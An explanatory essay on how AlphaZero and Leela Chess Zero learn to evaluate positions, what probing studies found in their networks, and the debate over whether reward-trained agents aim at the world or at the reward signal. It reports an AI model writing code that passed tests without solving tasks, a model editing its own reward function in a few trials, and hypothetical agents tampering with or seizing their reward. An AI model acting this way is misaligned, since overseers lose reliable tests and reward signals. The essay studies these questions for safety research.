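# Probing AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero for human chess concepts, and what the findings say about reward-seeking

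## How the networks learn to value a position, and the question about motivation

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in December 2017. It learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to study or advice about strategy. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion among conventional chess programs, after about four hours of training, and that the finished program played a hundred games against Stockfish without losing one. Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0) is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero that volunteers have developed since 2018.

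Both programs rely on a neural network that takes in a chess position and estimates who will win. The network learns to make this estimate through training. The programmers of Stockfish, at the time, instead chose features by hand, such as material (the pieces each side has left, weighted by their worth), king safety and the mobility of the pieces, then gave each feature a weight and added up the results. AlphaZero started with the rules of the game and very little else, yet researchers who later examined its network found many of the same features inside it. Their finding bears on whether trained systems in general end up aiming at some state of the world or at the score used in their training.

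### Two outputs and a search

Given a position $s$, the network computes

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, which are random numbers at the start. The output $v$ comes from the value head, the part of the network that estimates the result of the game for the side to move, on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). The output $\mathbf{p}$ comes from the policy head and gives a probability for each legal move. Both heads read from one shared stack of layers, the torso.

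AlphaZero's network receives the position as 119 eight-by-eight grids. Most of them mark where each kind of piece stands, now and in the seven previous positions. The others cover castling rights, repetitions, the side to move and two move counters. No grid holds a material count, a measure of king safety or the game's result.

The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search before choosing a move, rather than simply playing the one the policy head rates highest. The search explores lines of play through many simulations (800 per move during AlphaZero's training). Each simulation starts from the current position and steps forward one move at a time until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once. The search then works back along the path, averaging $v$ into the record of each move and flipping its sign at each step, because whatever favours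 White hurts Black. When a simulation reaches checkmate or a draw by rule, the program scores the result exactly, without using the network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe this procedure for Leela, whose search follows AlphaZero's closely, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

The selection rule settles which way a simulation goes. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, write it out: at each position $s$, the search takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

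$$Q(s,a) + C(s)\,\sqrt{N(s)}\;\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

- $Q(s,a)$ is the average of all evaluations so far in the lines that begin with $a$, from the standpoint of the side to move.
- $P(s,a)$ is the prior, meaning the probability that the policy head gave to $a$.
- $N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that took $a$ from $s$, and $N(s)$ is the total of those counts over all legal moves.
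- $C(s)$ is a factor that sets how much the search explores.

The search can therefore choose a move because it has turned out well so far (high $Q$) or because the policy head favours it and few simulations have tried it. The prior has less influence as the move's visit count grows. The factor $C(s)$ is $\log\frac{1+N(s)+c_{base}}{c_{base}} + c_{init}$, which changes little over a short search. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) uses 19,652 for $c_{base}$ and 2.5 for $c_{init}$, so $C(s)$ rises from 2.5 to about 2.54 over 800 simulations.

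When the simulations end, the program counts how many times it visited each move at the root. It divides these counts by their total to get the vector $\boldsymbol\pi$, which it uses to choose a move. The network guides the search and keeps it narrow. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

### One position through a training step

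After each self-play game the program scores the final position by the rules and records the result, $z$, as −1, 0 or +1. Every position that it keeps from the game gets that same result (with the sign turned for the other side), including positions from before a blunder that the opponent failed to punish. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

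The squared difference trains the value head to predict the result. The middle term, a cross-entropy, trains the policy head to match its probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ to the search's visit shares $\boldsymbol\pi$. It is the negative sum, over the moves, of each visit share times the logarithm of the matching probability. The last term, which is unrelated to chess, is a small penalty on large parameters, weighted by the constant $c$.

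Suppose White is to move and only three moves deserve attention: a pawn capture, a knight sacrifice and a quiet king move. (The numbers are invented, though they obey the rules above.) The network outputs $v = 0.10$, a shade better than even for White, and priors of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. After 100 simulations the capture has 70 visits and an average value of 0.10. The sacrifice has 25 visits, and its average has just jumped to 0.25 because a few simulations ran into a strong attack. The king move has 5 visits and an average of −0.20. With $C = 2.5$ the rule gives

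- capture: $0.10 + 2.5 \times 0.60 \times 10/71 = 0.31$
- sacrifice: $0.25 + 2.5 \times 0.30 \times 10/26 = 0.54$
- king move: $-0.20 + 2.5 \times 0.10 \times 10/6 = 0.22$

so simulation 101 goes into the sacrifice, against the policy head's first preference. By simulation 800 the visits stand at 160, 624 and 16, which makes $\boldsymbol\pi = (0.20, 0.78, 0.02)$. White plays the sacrifice and, forty moves later, wins. The record for this position now reads $z = +1$.

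In the training step, the value term is $(1 - 0.10)^2 = 0.81$ and the policy term is $-(0.20\ln 0.60 + 0.78\ln 0.30 + 0.02\ln 0.10)$, or about 1.09. Leaving the penalty aside, the loss is 1.90. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. Afterwards the same position might yield $v = 0.12$ and priors of 0.58, 0.33 and 0.09, for a loss of about 1.80. In practice each step uses 4,096 positions, so a single lucky win has little effect. Over many similar positions, the $v$ that minimises the squared error is the average result. If ten such positions led to six wins, three draws and a loss, the best $v$ is 0.5.

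Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 of these steps on 44 million games of chess. The updated network immediately guides the search that plays the next games. Because the search chooses better moves than the policy head would alone, training the policy head toward the search's choices gives the next search better priors.

The game result $z$ appears only in the value term of the loss, which matters a good deal for any discussion of motives. The policy head learns to imitate the search, so the result affects it indirectly, mostly through the value estimates that guided the simulations.

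### From AlphaZero's network to Leela's

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero from scratch for a million steps to study its network. The torso has 20 convolutional layers. A convolution recomputes the numbers attached to each square from that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same small filters across the board. Each layer does this twice and adds the result to its input. It outputs 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 in all. McGrath and colleagues looked for chess concepts in these numbers, which are called the layer's activations.

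DeepMind did not publish AlphaZero's code, and Maharaj and colleagues recount that Leela began as an attempt to reproduce AlphaZero with pooled computing power. Like AlphaZero's, Leela's early networks were convolutional, and they had trouble with pieces that act from far away. In Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), the developers attribute this trouble to the design, in which information travels one square per convolution. A piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven convolutions to affect the numbers for a1.

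Leela's present networks are transformers, the kind of network used in large language models. Each of the 64 squares is one token, a vector of at least several hundred numbers. In every layer, each square can use information from any other square directly, through attention weights that the network recomputes for each position. An extra module adjusts those weights to suit the position, so that two squares a bishop's move apart can be treated as close even when they are in opposite corners. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) put a transformer with 191 million parameters into the Leela engine and played it against the same engine with a convolutional network of about equal size. At the fastest of three time controls, the transformer version won 846 games, drew 931 and lost 223.

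Monroe and colleagues trained that transformer on a fixed store of games that another Leela network had played against itself in an April 2024 run. Unlike in AlphaZero's loop, the new network's own moves never shaped its training data. The training targets were still the game's result and the search's move counts. Leela's value head also differs from AlphaZero's by outputting separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The search uses the win probability minus the loss probability, so 55, 35 and 10 per cent give 0.45. Another head predicts how many moves remain, which the search can use to prefer shorter wins.

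Most of the work on Leela's internals concerns a smaller transformer with 15 layers and 768 numbers per square. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives its size as 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million. The larger network also has 15 layers and uses squares as tokens. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which adapts the larger network, applies findings from the smaller one to it because of these similarities. That is a sensible guess, but weaker evidence than measuring the larger network directly.

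### Reward, value and motivation

Reward is the number that training records as its measure of success, which in chess is the result $z$. Value is a forecast of reward from a given position onwards. The two are easy to confuse because a good forecast looks so much like a score. The Bellman equation, which Maharaj and colleagues apply to chess, keeps them apart:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ u(s,a) + \sum_{s^*} \Pr(s^* \mid s,a)\, V(s^*) \Big\}$$

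Here $u(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for playing $a$ in position $s$, and $\Pr(s^* \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the next position is $s^*$. A move that gives checkmate earns $u = 1$, and a move that leaves the game running earns 0. Capturing the enemy queen for free therefore earns no immediate reward, but it raises $V$.

Motivation is different from either. To ascribe a motivation to a system is to make a claim about what its choices aim at, including in situations that never arose in training. Suppose a robot picks apples into a crate on a scale, and a computer awards a point for every kilogram. A robot with a world-based motivation aims at a state of the world, in this case apples in the crate, while a robot with a signal-based motivation aims at the points and would be just as willing to get them by leaning on the scale. If only apples ever weighed on the scale during training, the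 two robots may behave identically for years. The difference would show only when there was a way to earn points without adding apples and the robot was able to use it.

In chess, the state of the world is the opponent's king in checkmate and the reward signal is the recorded result, but the two do not always match. McGrath and colleagues let only 20 per cent of their self-play games run to the end. In the other 80 per cent, the program resigned for a side once the value estimate gave that side an expected score of 5 per cent or less, which corresponds to a $v$ of about −0.9. A game can therefore be recorded as +1 because the network estimated that a win was likely, even though no checkmate took place. Silver and colleagues recorded a draw when a game ran too long.

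Part of AlphaZero's goal is visible in code that people wrote. The program plays the moves that its search visits most, and the search concentrates on moves with high predicted results, so the system is built to steer towards a high $v$. The code does not show what $v$ and the layers beneath it have come to represent.

A linear probe is a simple regression that researchers fit to a network's activations while the network stays fixed. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the journal version of their study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used such probes to recover a broad range of human concepts from the torso, including material and king safety. Jenner and colleagues found signs that Leela's network works out future moves. These findings all concern pieces on a board rather than a number in a training record. They leave open whether the concepts tell us what the system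 is after, or whether the same concepts would appear in any network that had learned to forecast the recorded result, whatever its choices aimed at.

One answer is that the concepts are evidence against reward-seeking, because a network that represents the board in these terms looks like part of a system that aims at states of the board. A rival answer is that the concepts show only which features predict winning, and a system seeking the reward signal would need those features just as much. A third is that chess provides no way to settle the question, because winning and the reward signal go together so reliably that the distal and proximal models of reward lead to the same moves. In the distal model, reward comes from the intended state of the world, and in the proximal model, it comes from the physical process that delivers it.

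## The case that board concepts count against reward-seeking

The view that AlphaZero's chess concepts count against reward-seeking depends on an account of what reward does to a network during training. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, gave a widely cited version in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. Those computations mostly concern things in the agent's world, so the trained agent will probably aim at those things, with reward itself a minor aim at most.

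### What reward does in training

Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Those thoughts were probably about the shop being nearby, or getting out a wallet to pay. Few of them were about reward, so the person mostly becomes more inclined to deal with shops, wallets and slices of pizza. Someone already eating pizza for the reward would become more reward-focused, but Turner sees no reason to assume that starting point.

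The same goes for a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The button strengthens whatever was active just before, such as recognising trash and gripping it. If the robot later works out what the button does and considers pressing it, no earlier reward will have strengthened a computation that aimed at the button. A robot that aims at tidiness could also foresee that pressing the button would make it aim at button presses instead, and that less trash would then reach the can.

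Turner was writing about policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that fits this description well. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, an agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, receives reward $R$ and has its parameters changed by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gave the action, $\alpha$ is a small constant and $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward only determines how far the parameters move along that direction, and whether they move forwards or backwards. With $b = 0.4$, a reward of 1 makes the action more likely, and a reward of 0 makes it less likely, with a step two thirds as large. The rule doesn't require the network to receive $R$ as an input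 or to predict it.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always comes with reward as much as for reward itself. This is a reply to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and so for agents that want it. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced animals that want food and company.

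In the discussion under the essay, a critic replied that training would favour the task over the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, because wherever they differ, an agent that aims at reward will score higher. This is a serious objection for most real tasks, where the scoring doesn't fully capture the goal. Chess comes unusually close to meeting the critic's condition, with exceptions such as games that end by resignation.

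The human examples give weaker support than they seem to. Turner concedes in a footnote that if most people had to choose between pizza and the pleasure it gives, with no way to have both, they would take the pleasure.

### The argument from chess

Turner's essay does not discuss the concepts inside AlphaZero's network. Put together with the probing results, its account of reward yields an argument in four steps:

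1. The network represents the state of the board, including the human concepts that linear probes recover.
2. The program's choices depend on these representations, through the two heads and the search.
3. The probes have turned up no representation of a reward register, meaning the place in the computer's memory that holds the recorded result.
4. Training on reward has therefore produced a system that steers by states of its world, and other agents trained on reward will probably turn out the same way.

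McGrath and colleagues state the first step and supply the evidence for it. The second step follows from the design only in its general form, and experiments are needed to show whether the value head uses the particular quantities that the probes recover. The third step and the link from chess to the fourth are a reconstruction. Turner bases the general conclusion on how reward acts in training, and McGrath and colleagues were studying whether people can understand such networks, not what the networks aim at.

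The third step is the weakest. In probing, a concept is a function of the chess position, and the contents of a memory register are not. AlphaZero's network also receives no input that varies with the register during play. A search for the register would therefore probably find nothing, whatever the system's choices aimed at. The step is weaker still under Turner's definition of a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. Turner allows that such an agent might contain no explicit representation of reward.

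The reverse inference is stronger. A system with no information about a register cannot plan to change it, so AlphaZero is not planning to overwrite its results. That is a good reason to deny that AlphaZero seeks the signal in this sense. But it depends on what the programmers gave the network as input, so it does not apply to an agent that can read about its own training or open the files where its scores are kept.

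AlphaZero also learns by a different rule from the one Turner's essay concerns, since its value head learns to match the recorded result. The opposing view starts from this difference. Turner nonetheless expected, in a footnote, that a tree search relying on a network's evaluations would not optimise reward. Turner suggested that this probably depended on how much of the computation came from search during play.

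The writer Gwern Branwen disputed this. Branwen argued that, given enough time, the search would reach the end of every line and score each ending with the true reward, so errors in the network's estimates would no longer matter. On this view, the network provides shortcuts for the search. Branwen pointed to Go and chess programs that, when ahead, give up territory or pieces to make the win safer, because their reward depends only on who wins. Turner replied that training an evaluator on a signal and searching with it does not make the whole system pursue that signal rather than something that accompanied it in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces.

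Branwen's examples are good evidence that such programs do not value pieces for their own sake, but much weaker evidence that they value the register. AlphaZero's search scores a checkmate by the rules and never uses the training record, so even a search of unlimited depth would look for checkmates. AlphaZero's real search also covers only a tiny fraction of the game, and most of its evaluations come from the network, which favours Turner's side by Turner's own test. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) addressed the wider dispute by asking for proofs, or failing that, experiments, to show which learning algorithms treat reward as their target.

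### Do different learners settle on the same concepts?

Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, was struck that AlphaZero had learned abstractions people can interpret, even though it was trained without human data. Mini thought this was relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth developed. According to this hypothesis, the world can be summarised compactly, and many different learners will arrive at much the same summaries.

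In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner split the hypothesis in two. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and they list AlphaZero's human chess concepts among the evidence for it. The redundant information hypothesis is a proposal for describing those abstractions mathematically, and the chess results have little to do with it.

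Their explanation of why learners might converge uses a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to track the cat's position and direction of movement, which have lasting effects, but not each of the cat's hairs, because noise soon drowns out any effect a single hair could have. Similarly, a chess player needs to keep track of an exposed king because it can matter for the next thirty moves.

If universality holds, it supports the fourth step of the chess argument, because other agents would also represent their surroundings in terms of objects and situations, and any goals they acquired could be built from those representations. Chan and colleagues make a related point about people, who mostly care about high-level things like their families and seldom about exact arrangements of matter. A theory of abstraction might therefore help identify what a machine-learning system cares about.

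The evidence from other networks is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that image networks often develop similar internal circuits, but that some features appear in one network and not in another similar one. Networks trained on a group theory task learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the same data in the same sequence. Later work also found signs that AlphaZero's network has some concepts that human players lack.

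There is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use universality as evidence about motives. Write $W$ for a world-based motivation, $S$ for a signal-based one and $C$ for the discovery of board concepts. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(W \mid C)}{P(S \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid W)}{P(C \mid S)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(S)}$$

The discovery should change our minds only to the extent that the middle ratio differs from 1. But if nearly every competent learner learns the same concepts, a signal-seeking chess player would have them too. A stronger case for natural abstractions therefore makes the concepts weaker evidence about an agent's goals. Suppose the chance of finding the concepts is 95 per cent under $W$ and 90 per cent under $S$ (invented figures). The odds then shift by a factor of only about 1.06. Chan and colleagues remark that the mouse would need the same abstractions for many goals other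 than escaping.

### Understanding reward without wanting it

The AI researcher Michael Cohen takes the opposite view of advanced agents. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), Cohen argues that such an agent would consider both the distal and the proximal model of its reward and have an incentive to find out which is right. Turner and frequent collaborator Quintin Pope had objected that an agent that isn't trying to get reward has no reason to form hypotheses about where reward comes from.

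Cohen concedes to the objectors that in chess, an agent that only tries to win could collect reward at a superhuman rate without ever aiming at it. But Cohen then describes an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each fifty times. To do well, it must use the rewards from its early attempts to discover what earns them. The objectors answer that people do this by starting with prior ideas of what counts as success and adjusting them to each game. Cohen replies that when reward is the measure of success, looking for the cause of success is the same as looking for the cause of reward. An agent that had learned this strategy in games would then have reason to try it elsewhere.

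AlphaZero never faces such a task. It gets no reward while choosing a move, and the rules of chess do not change between games.

Cohen also rejects the comparison with people, arguing that evolution gave us many desires directly. For instance, we feel attraction before any experience could have rewarded it. In Cohen's view, our lack of interest in maximising dopamine is therefore weak evidence about an agent trained on reward alone. Pope and Turner's shard theory explains human values as the product of learning in a brain that starts out largely random. A commenter on Cohen's essay pointed out that the theory does include inborn reward circuits. This corrects Cohen's description of the theory but doesn't settle how much of human motivation is inborn.

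The same commenter raised the main objection, that an agent can work out where reward comes from and still not want it. A monk might abstain from narcotics because of a suspicion that they would feel more rewarding than any meditation so far and would shift the monk's goals towards the drug. Likewise, an agent might pursue a high score because it likes games or is competitive, without wanting reward for its own sake.

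Cohen answered that the argument doesn't need to consider final interests. If a player takes reward as evidence of success, learns what produces it and pursues that, then the player is deliberately optimising reward, whatever the deeper reason. Cohen compared this to predicting that Edward Snowden would probably end up in jail if he tried to enter the White House, which we can do without knowing why he wanted to get in.

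The commenter argued that the deeper reason does matter, because a competent agent keeps learning new means while its final goals stay fixed. Another reply described a video game player who does not want points from cheating. This player behaves like a reward maximiser only if "reward" means the points that honest play would have earned.

The Snowden comparison works as long as both motives lead to the same actions. It fails once cheating becomes possible, which is the situation Cohen's forecast of catastrophe concerns, so the commenter has the stronger argument here. However, this doesn't refute Cohen's video game argument. The monk example shows that an agent could understand reward and turn it down, but not that training on thousands of unfamiliar games would produce such an agent.

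Pope added that an AI might seize the button to stop anyone else from changing its goals. So even an agent caught tampering with its reward might not want reward.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the debate had extended to language models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cut corners on programming tasks, for example by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Olli Järviniemi, who had written and then withdrawn a favourable review of Turner's essay, reinstated the review with a clarification. Järviniemi still thought it wrong to assume that trained agents want reward by definition, but now considered various forms of reward-seeking very likely and gave Sonnet's behaviour as a real example.

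In December 2025 Turner disputed the example, distinguishing reward optimisation, in which a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, from specification gaming, in which it finds an unintended way to satisfy the stated task. Hard-coding the answers to a test is specification gaming. Turner also cited an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step into editing its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. One reader replied that recent models seem to aim at whatever counts as solving the task, even by tampering with tests, and that this aim is closer to reward than to what the user intended.

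Turner also conceded a weakness in the older argument that reward-seeking would need to take hold early in training, before an agent could know anything about reward. Language models read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before their reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner now rates direct reward optimisation as more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously. A published result would refute this prediction if it showed a system choosing a higher signal over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and trying to influence the signal itself, without having been instructed or specially trained to do so.

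The argument that Turner withdrew still holds for AlphaZero, whose parameters start random and whose inputs are chess positions. Chess results are therefore a poor guide to language models on the point that changed Turner's mind.

*Physics of RL* (2026) gives a second reason for caution, using a mathematical toy model. In the model, an agent attempts a task either by reasoning about reward or by relying on local skill. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, and each improves with use. On a single task, reasoning about reward can become dominant if it starts ahead and the local skill is slow to catch up, or if it improves much faster. Adding more tasks tends to favour it, provided it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the local skills do. Even a very small initial tendency to reason about reward can then come to dominate if the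 training is varied enough. The variety required grows roughly as a power of how rare the tendency was at the start.

The model rests on strong assumptions, including that local skill contributes nothing to the reward-seeking approach, and its numbers have not been tested on real systems. Under its definition, an agent is reward-seeking if it reasons about reward for any purpose, which is a looser standard than Turner's. Its central idea is still plausible, and Turner allowed for a similar one in 2022: if an agent is trained both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen its reward-based thinking, while only the mazes would strengthen its skill at mazes. AlphaZero trained on one game and began with no tendency to reason about reward, so one would expect its network to be full of board concepts even if broadly trained agents came to seek reward.

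## The case that they show only what predicts winning

The loss that trains AlphaZero's value head is enough to explain why the network represents human concepts such as material and king safety, since they help it predict a game's result. If this explanation is right, any network that predicts results well will probably represent them, and finding them is almost no evidence about motive.

### Why a good forecast needs the concepts

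Take one position $s$ and all the games that pass through it. Some end in wins, some in draws and some in losses, so $z$ varies around an average, $m(s) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid s]$. For any output $v$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(z-v)^2 \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[(z-m(s))^2 \mid s] + (m(s)-v)^2$$

This follows from writing $z-v$ as $(z-m)+(m-v)$ and squaring it. The cross term, $2(z-m)(m-v)$, averages to zero because $m$ is the average of $z$. The average of $(z-m)^2$ is the spread of the results, which doesn't depend on $v$. The remaining term, $(m-v)^2$, is zero when $v = m(s)$ and positive otherwise. Training with squared error therefore moves $v$ towards the expected result.

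AlphaZero only approximates this. Outside the opening, few positions recur, so the network can't learn each position's average separately and has to rely on features that many positions share. The target also changes during training, because the expected result is an average over games the program plays against itself, and its play keeps improving.

Suppose a forecast uses only some set of features $\varphi$. Its best output is then the average result among positions that share those features. Adding a further feature $f$ lowers the smallest achievable loss by

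$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid \varphi, f] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid \varphi]\big)^2\Big]$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only if $f$ doesn't change the expected result once $\varphi$ is known. So gradient descent favours any feature that improves the forecast, as long as the network has the capacity for it and can learn to compute it.

Consider four kinds of position, all equally common, with invented results for the side to move:

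| Position | Wins | Draws | Losses | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra knight, safe king | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.75 |
| Extra knight, exposed king | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.20 |
| Level material, safe king | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.00 |
| Level material, exposed king | 15% | 25% | 60% | −0.45 |

A network that uses neither feature does best by always predicting 0.125, for an average squared error of 0.734. If it learns to count material, it can predict 0.475 with the extra knight and −0.225 without it, which lowers the error to 0.612. If it also learns to use king safety, it can predict the exact averages in the last column, which lowers the error to 0.549. The remaining error comes from variation among games of the same kind. Tracking which of two knights started on b1 wouldn't lower the error, so training doesn't push the network to do so.

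The argument has a small gap. It implies that material must influence $v$, but not that a linear probe will find material as a separate quantity in some layer. A network could in principle blend its features so thoroughly that no simple regression recovered them. Linear probes do recover them, which is a discovery about how these networks organise information.

It is still not a discovery about aims, because the derivation doesn't depend on how anyone uses the forecast. The same network could drive a program that plays to lose. If the search selected the moves with the lowest values for its own side, the program would expose its king and give away its knights. The torso would be unchanged, so the same probes would find the same concepts in it with the same r².

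### What the discovery does to the odds

The odds formula given earlier can put numbers on this. Let $C$ now stand for finding material in the torso, and start with a prior of 50 per cent each for $W$ (a world-based motivation) and $S$ (a signal-based one). The probabilities that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If both kinds of player would encode material with probability 0.95, then

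$$P(W \mid C) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5} = 0.50$$

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the prior doesn't change. If the figure for signal-seeking players is 0.80, the ratio is about 1.19 and the posterior is $0.475/(0.475+0.400)$, or 54 per cent. For the posterior to reach 80 per cent, that figure would have to be about 0.24, meaning that about three out of four signal-seeking chess players play without any measure of material.

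The second figure could be low for some agents, such as one that can edit its own score and so has little need to learn chess. But AlphaZero could affect the recorded result only by choosing moves, so the two figures should be very close for a chess program of its kind.

Probing studies find many concepts, but the later findings add almost no evidence to the first, because they are far from independent given the motive. Once we know that a network forecasts chess results well enough to need to represent material, we should expect it to represent mobility and king safety too, under either hypothesis. If the findings were independent, ten of them with a likelihood ratio of 1.19 each would multiply to about 5.6, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 85.

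### Piece values under altered rules

If the concepts are there because they predict results, their weights should change when winning depends on different things. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) provides a way to check this. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, working with former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained AlphaZero from scratch on standard chess and on nine sets of altered rules. They then had each version play 10,000 fast games against itself and estimated what the pieces were worth.

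Their method was to predict the game's result from piece counts alone. For each position they listed the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, together with a constant, as a vector $d$. They fitted weights $w$ so that $\tanh(w^{\top}d)$ came as close as possible to $z$ in squared error. (The tanh function keeps the output between −1 and 1, and AlphaZero's own value head ends with it too.) Dividing by the weight of a pawn gives the familiar kind of piece value:

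| Rules | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Self-capture | 1 | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Torpedo | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The values for standard chess are close to the 3, 3, 5 and 9 that beginners learn, which suggests that the method works. The values hardly change in Self-capture chess, where players may capture their own pieces. Pawns are stronger in Torpedo chess, where they may advance two squares from anywhere on the board, and in Pawn-sideways chess, where they may move one square sideways in addition to their usual moves. Every other piece is therefore worth fewer pawns in these two variants.

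The piece values do change with what wins, and so does AlphaZero's play. Giving up a knight for two pawns is usually a bad trade in standard chess. In Pawn-sideways chess it is slightly favourable according to the estimated values, and Tomašev and colleagues noticed that AlphaZero often made such trades.

But these weights come from game results, not from the network. They show what someone would need to know to predict results well under each set of rules. For standard chess, McGrath and colleagues later fitted similar weights to the value head's output. For the variants, the inference from game results to the network relies on the derivation above and on AlphaZero having used $v$ to help choose its moves.

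AlphaZero's play in two of the variants is more revealing than the piece values. In the variant where stalemating the opponent counts as a win instead of a draw, it won 37.2 per cent of its decisive games by stalemate, and it often chose stalemate when checkmate was also available. In Self-capture chess it occasionally took its own queen, mostly for no purpose, in positions it was already winning. Tomašev and colleagues attribute this to training that gave no incentive to win quickly.

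These habits support Branwen's point that such programs do not value pieces for their own sake, and suggest the same is true of checkmate. They are evidence against a crude version of the view that board concepts reveal aims, in which the program cares about the things that probes find. They are consistent with a better version, in which it aims at winning and treats material as a means, and with the hypothesis that it aims at the recorded result, because an agent of either kind would value its knights differently when the rules changed. And because each version of the program was trained from scratch, we can't learn from the comparison what an already trained network would do if someone changed how its games were scored.

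### A network that learned the board without reward

AlphaZero learned its concepts while training on game results, which leaves open whether reward plays a special part in producing them. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models saw each game as a string of characters (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and so on) and learned only to predict the next character. They received no board, no rules and no reward for winning.

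The larger model nonetheless made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and scored 64 per cent against Stockfish at its weakest setting, roughly the level of a club player rated 1300. To test whether it kept track of the board, Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square to identify which of the twelve kinds of piece, if any, stood there. On games used to train neither the models nor the probes, the best probes were right for 99.6 per cent of squares in the 16-layer model and 99.1 per cent in the 8-layer model. Probes on untrained networks reached 74.7 and 75.0 per cent, so training to predict text closed nearly all of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy.

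The models also use this internal board. In 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, without changing the text of the game. If the model relies on the representation, it should then play as though the piece were gone. Without the edit, only about 41 per cent of the larger model's moves were legal on a board with the piece removed, because the model usually still moved that piece. With the edit, 92 per cent were legal. The edit also blurred the representation of some neighbouring pieces, but an increase this large is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

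The models also learned to estimate players' skill, which is even more telling about motive because it indicates that what a network learns depends on its prediction task. A probe on the larger model could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, against 69.3 per cent for an untrained network. Knowing a player's skill helps a model predict human moves, because strong and weak players move differently. It would be of little use to AlphaZero's value head, which is trained only on games between copies of the same program.

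The models don't play as well as they can, either. When games began with 20 random moves, the larger model scored only 16.7 per cent against Stockfish. A probe classified 99.4 per cent of such games as played by weak players, and Karvonen suggests that the model, although it represents the board in detail, was predicting the moves weak players would make. Adding a direction for high skill to its activations raised the score to 43.2 per cent. Subtracting that direction in ordinary games cut the score from 69.6 to 11.9 per cent.

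Although nobody rewarded the models, they learned from goal-directed behaviour, because the games came from people who were trying to win. That might explain the models' competence, but we still can't infer motives from concepts, since a network can evidently acquire the concepts by imitating people who have the motives.

A more serious limit is that Karvonen looked for piece placement, which AlphaZero receives as input, and did not look for material or king safety. Material is a weighted count of pieces, so a network that represents the position of every piece has the information to compute it. King safety is harder to compute, and a model that predicts moves might represent it differently from one that predicts results. The experiment shows that detailed knowledge of the board can arise without reward, but it doesn't show whether every concept found in AlphaZero would too.

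### Does a value estimate describe or direct?

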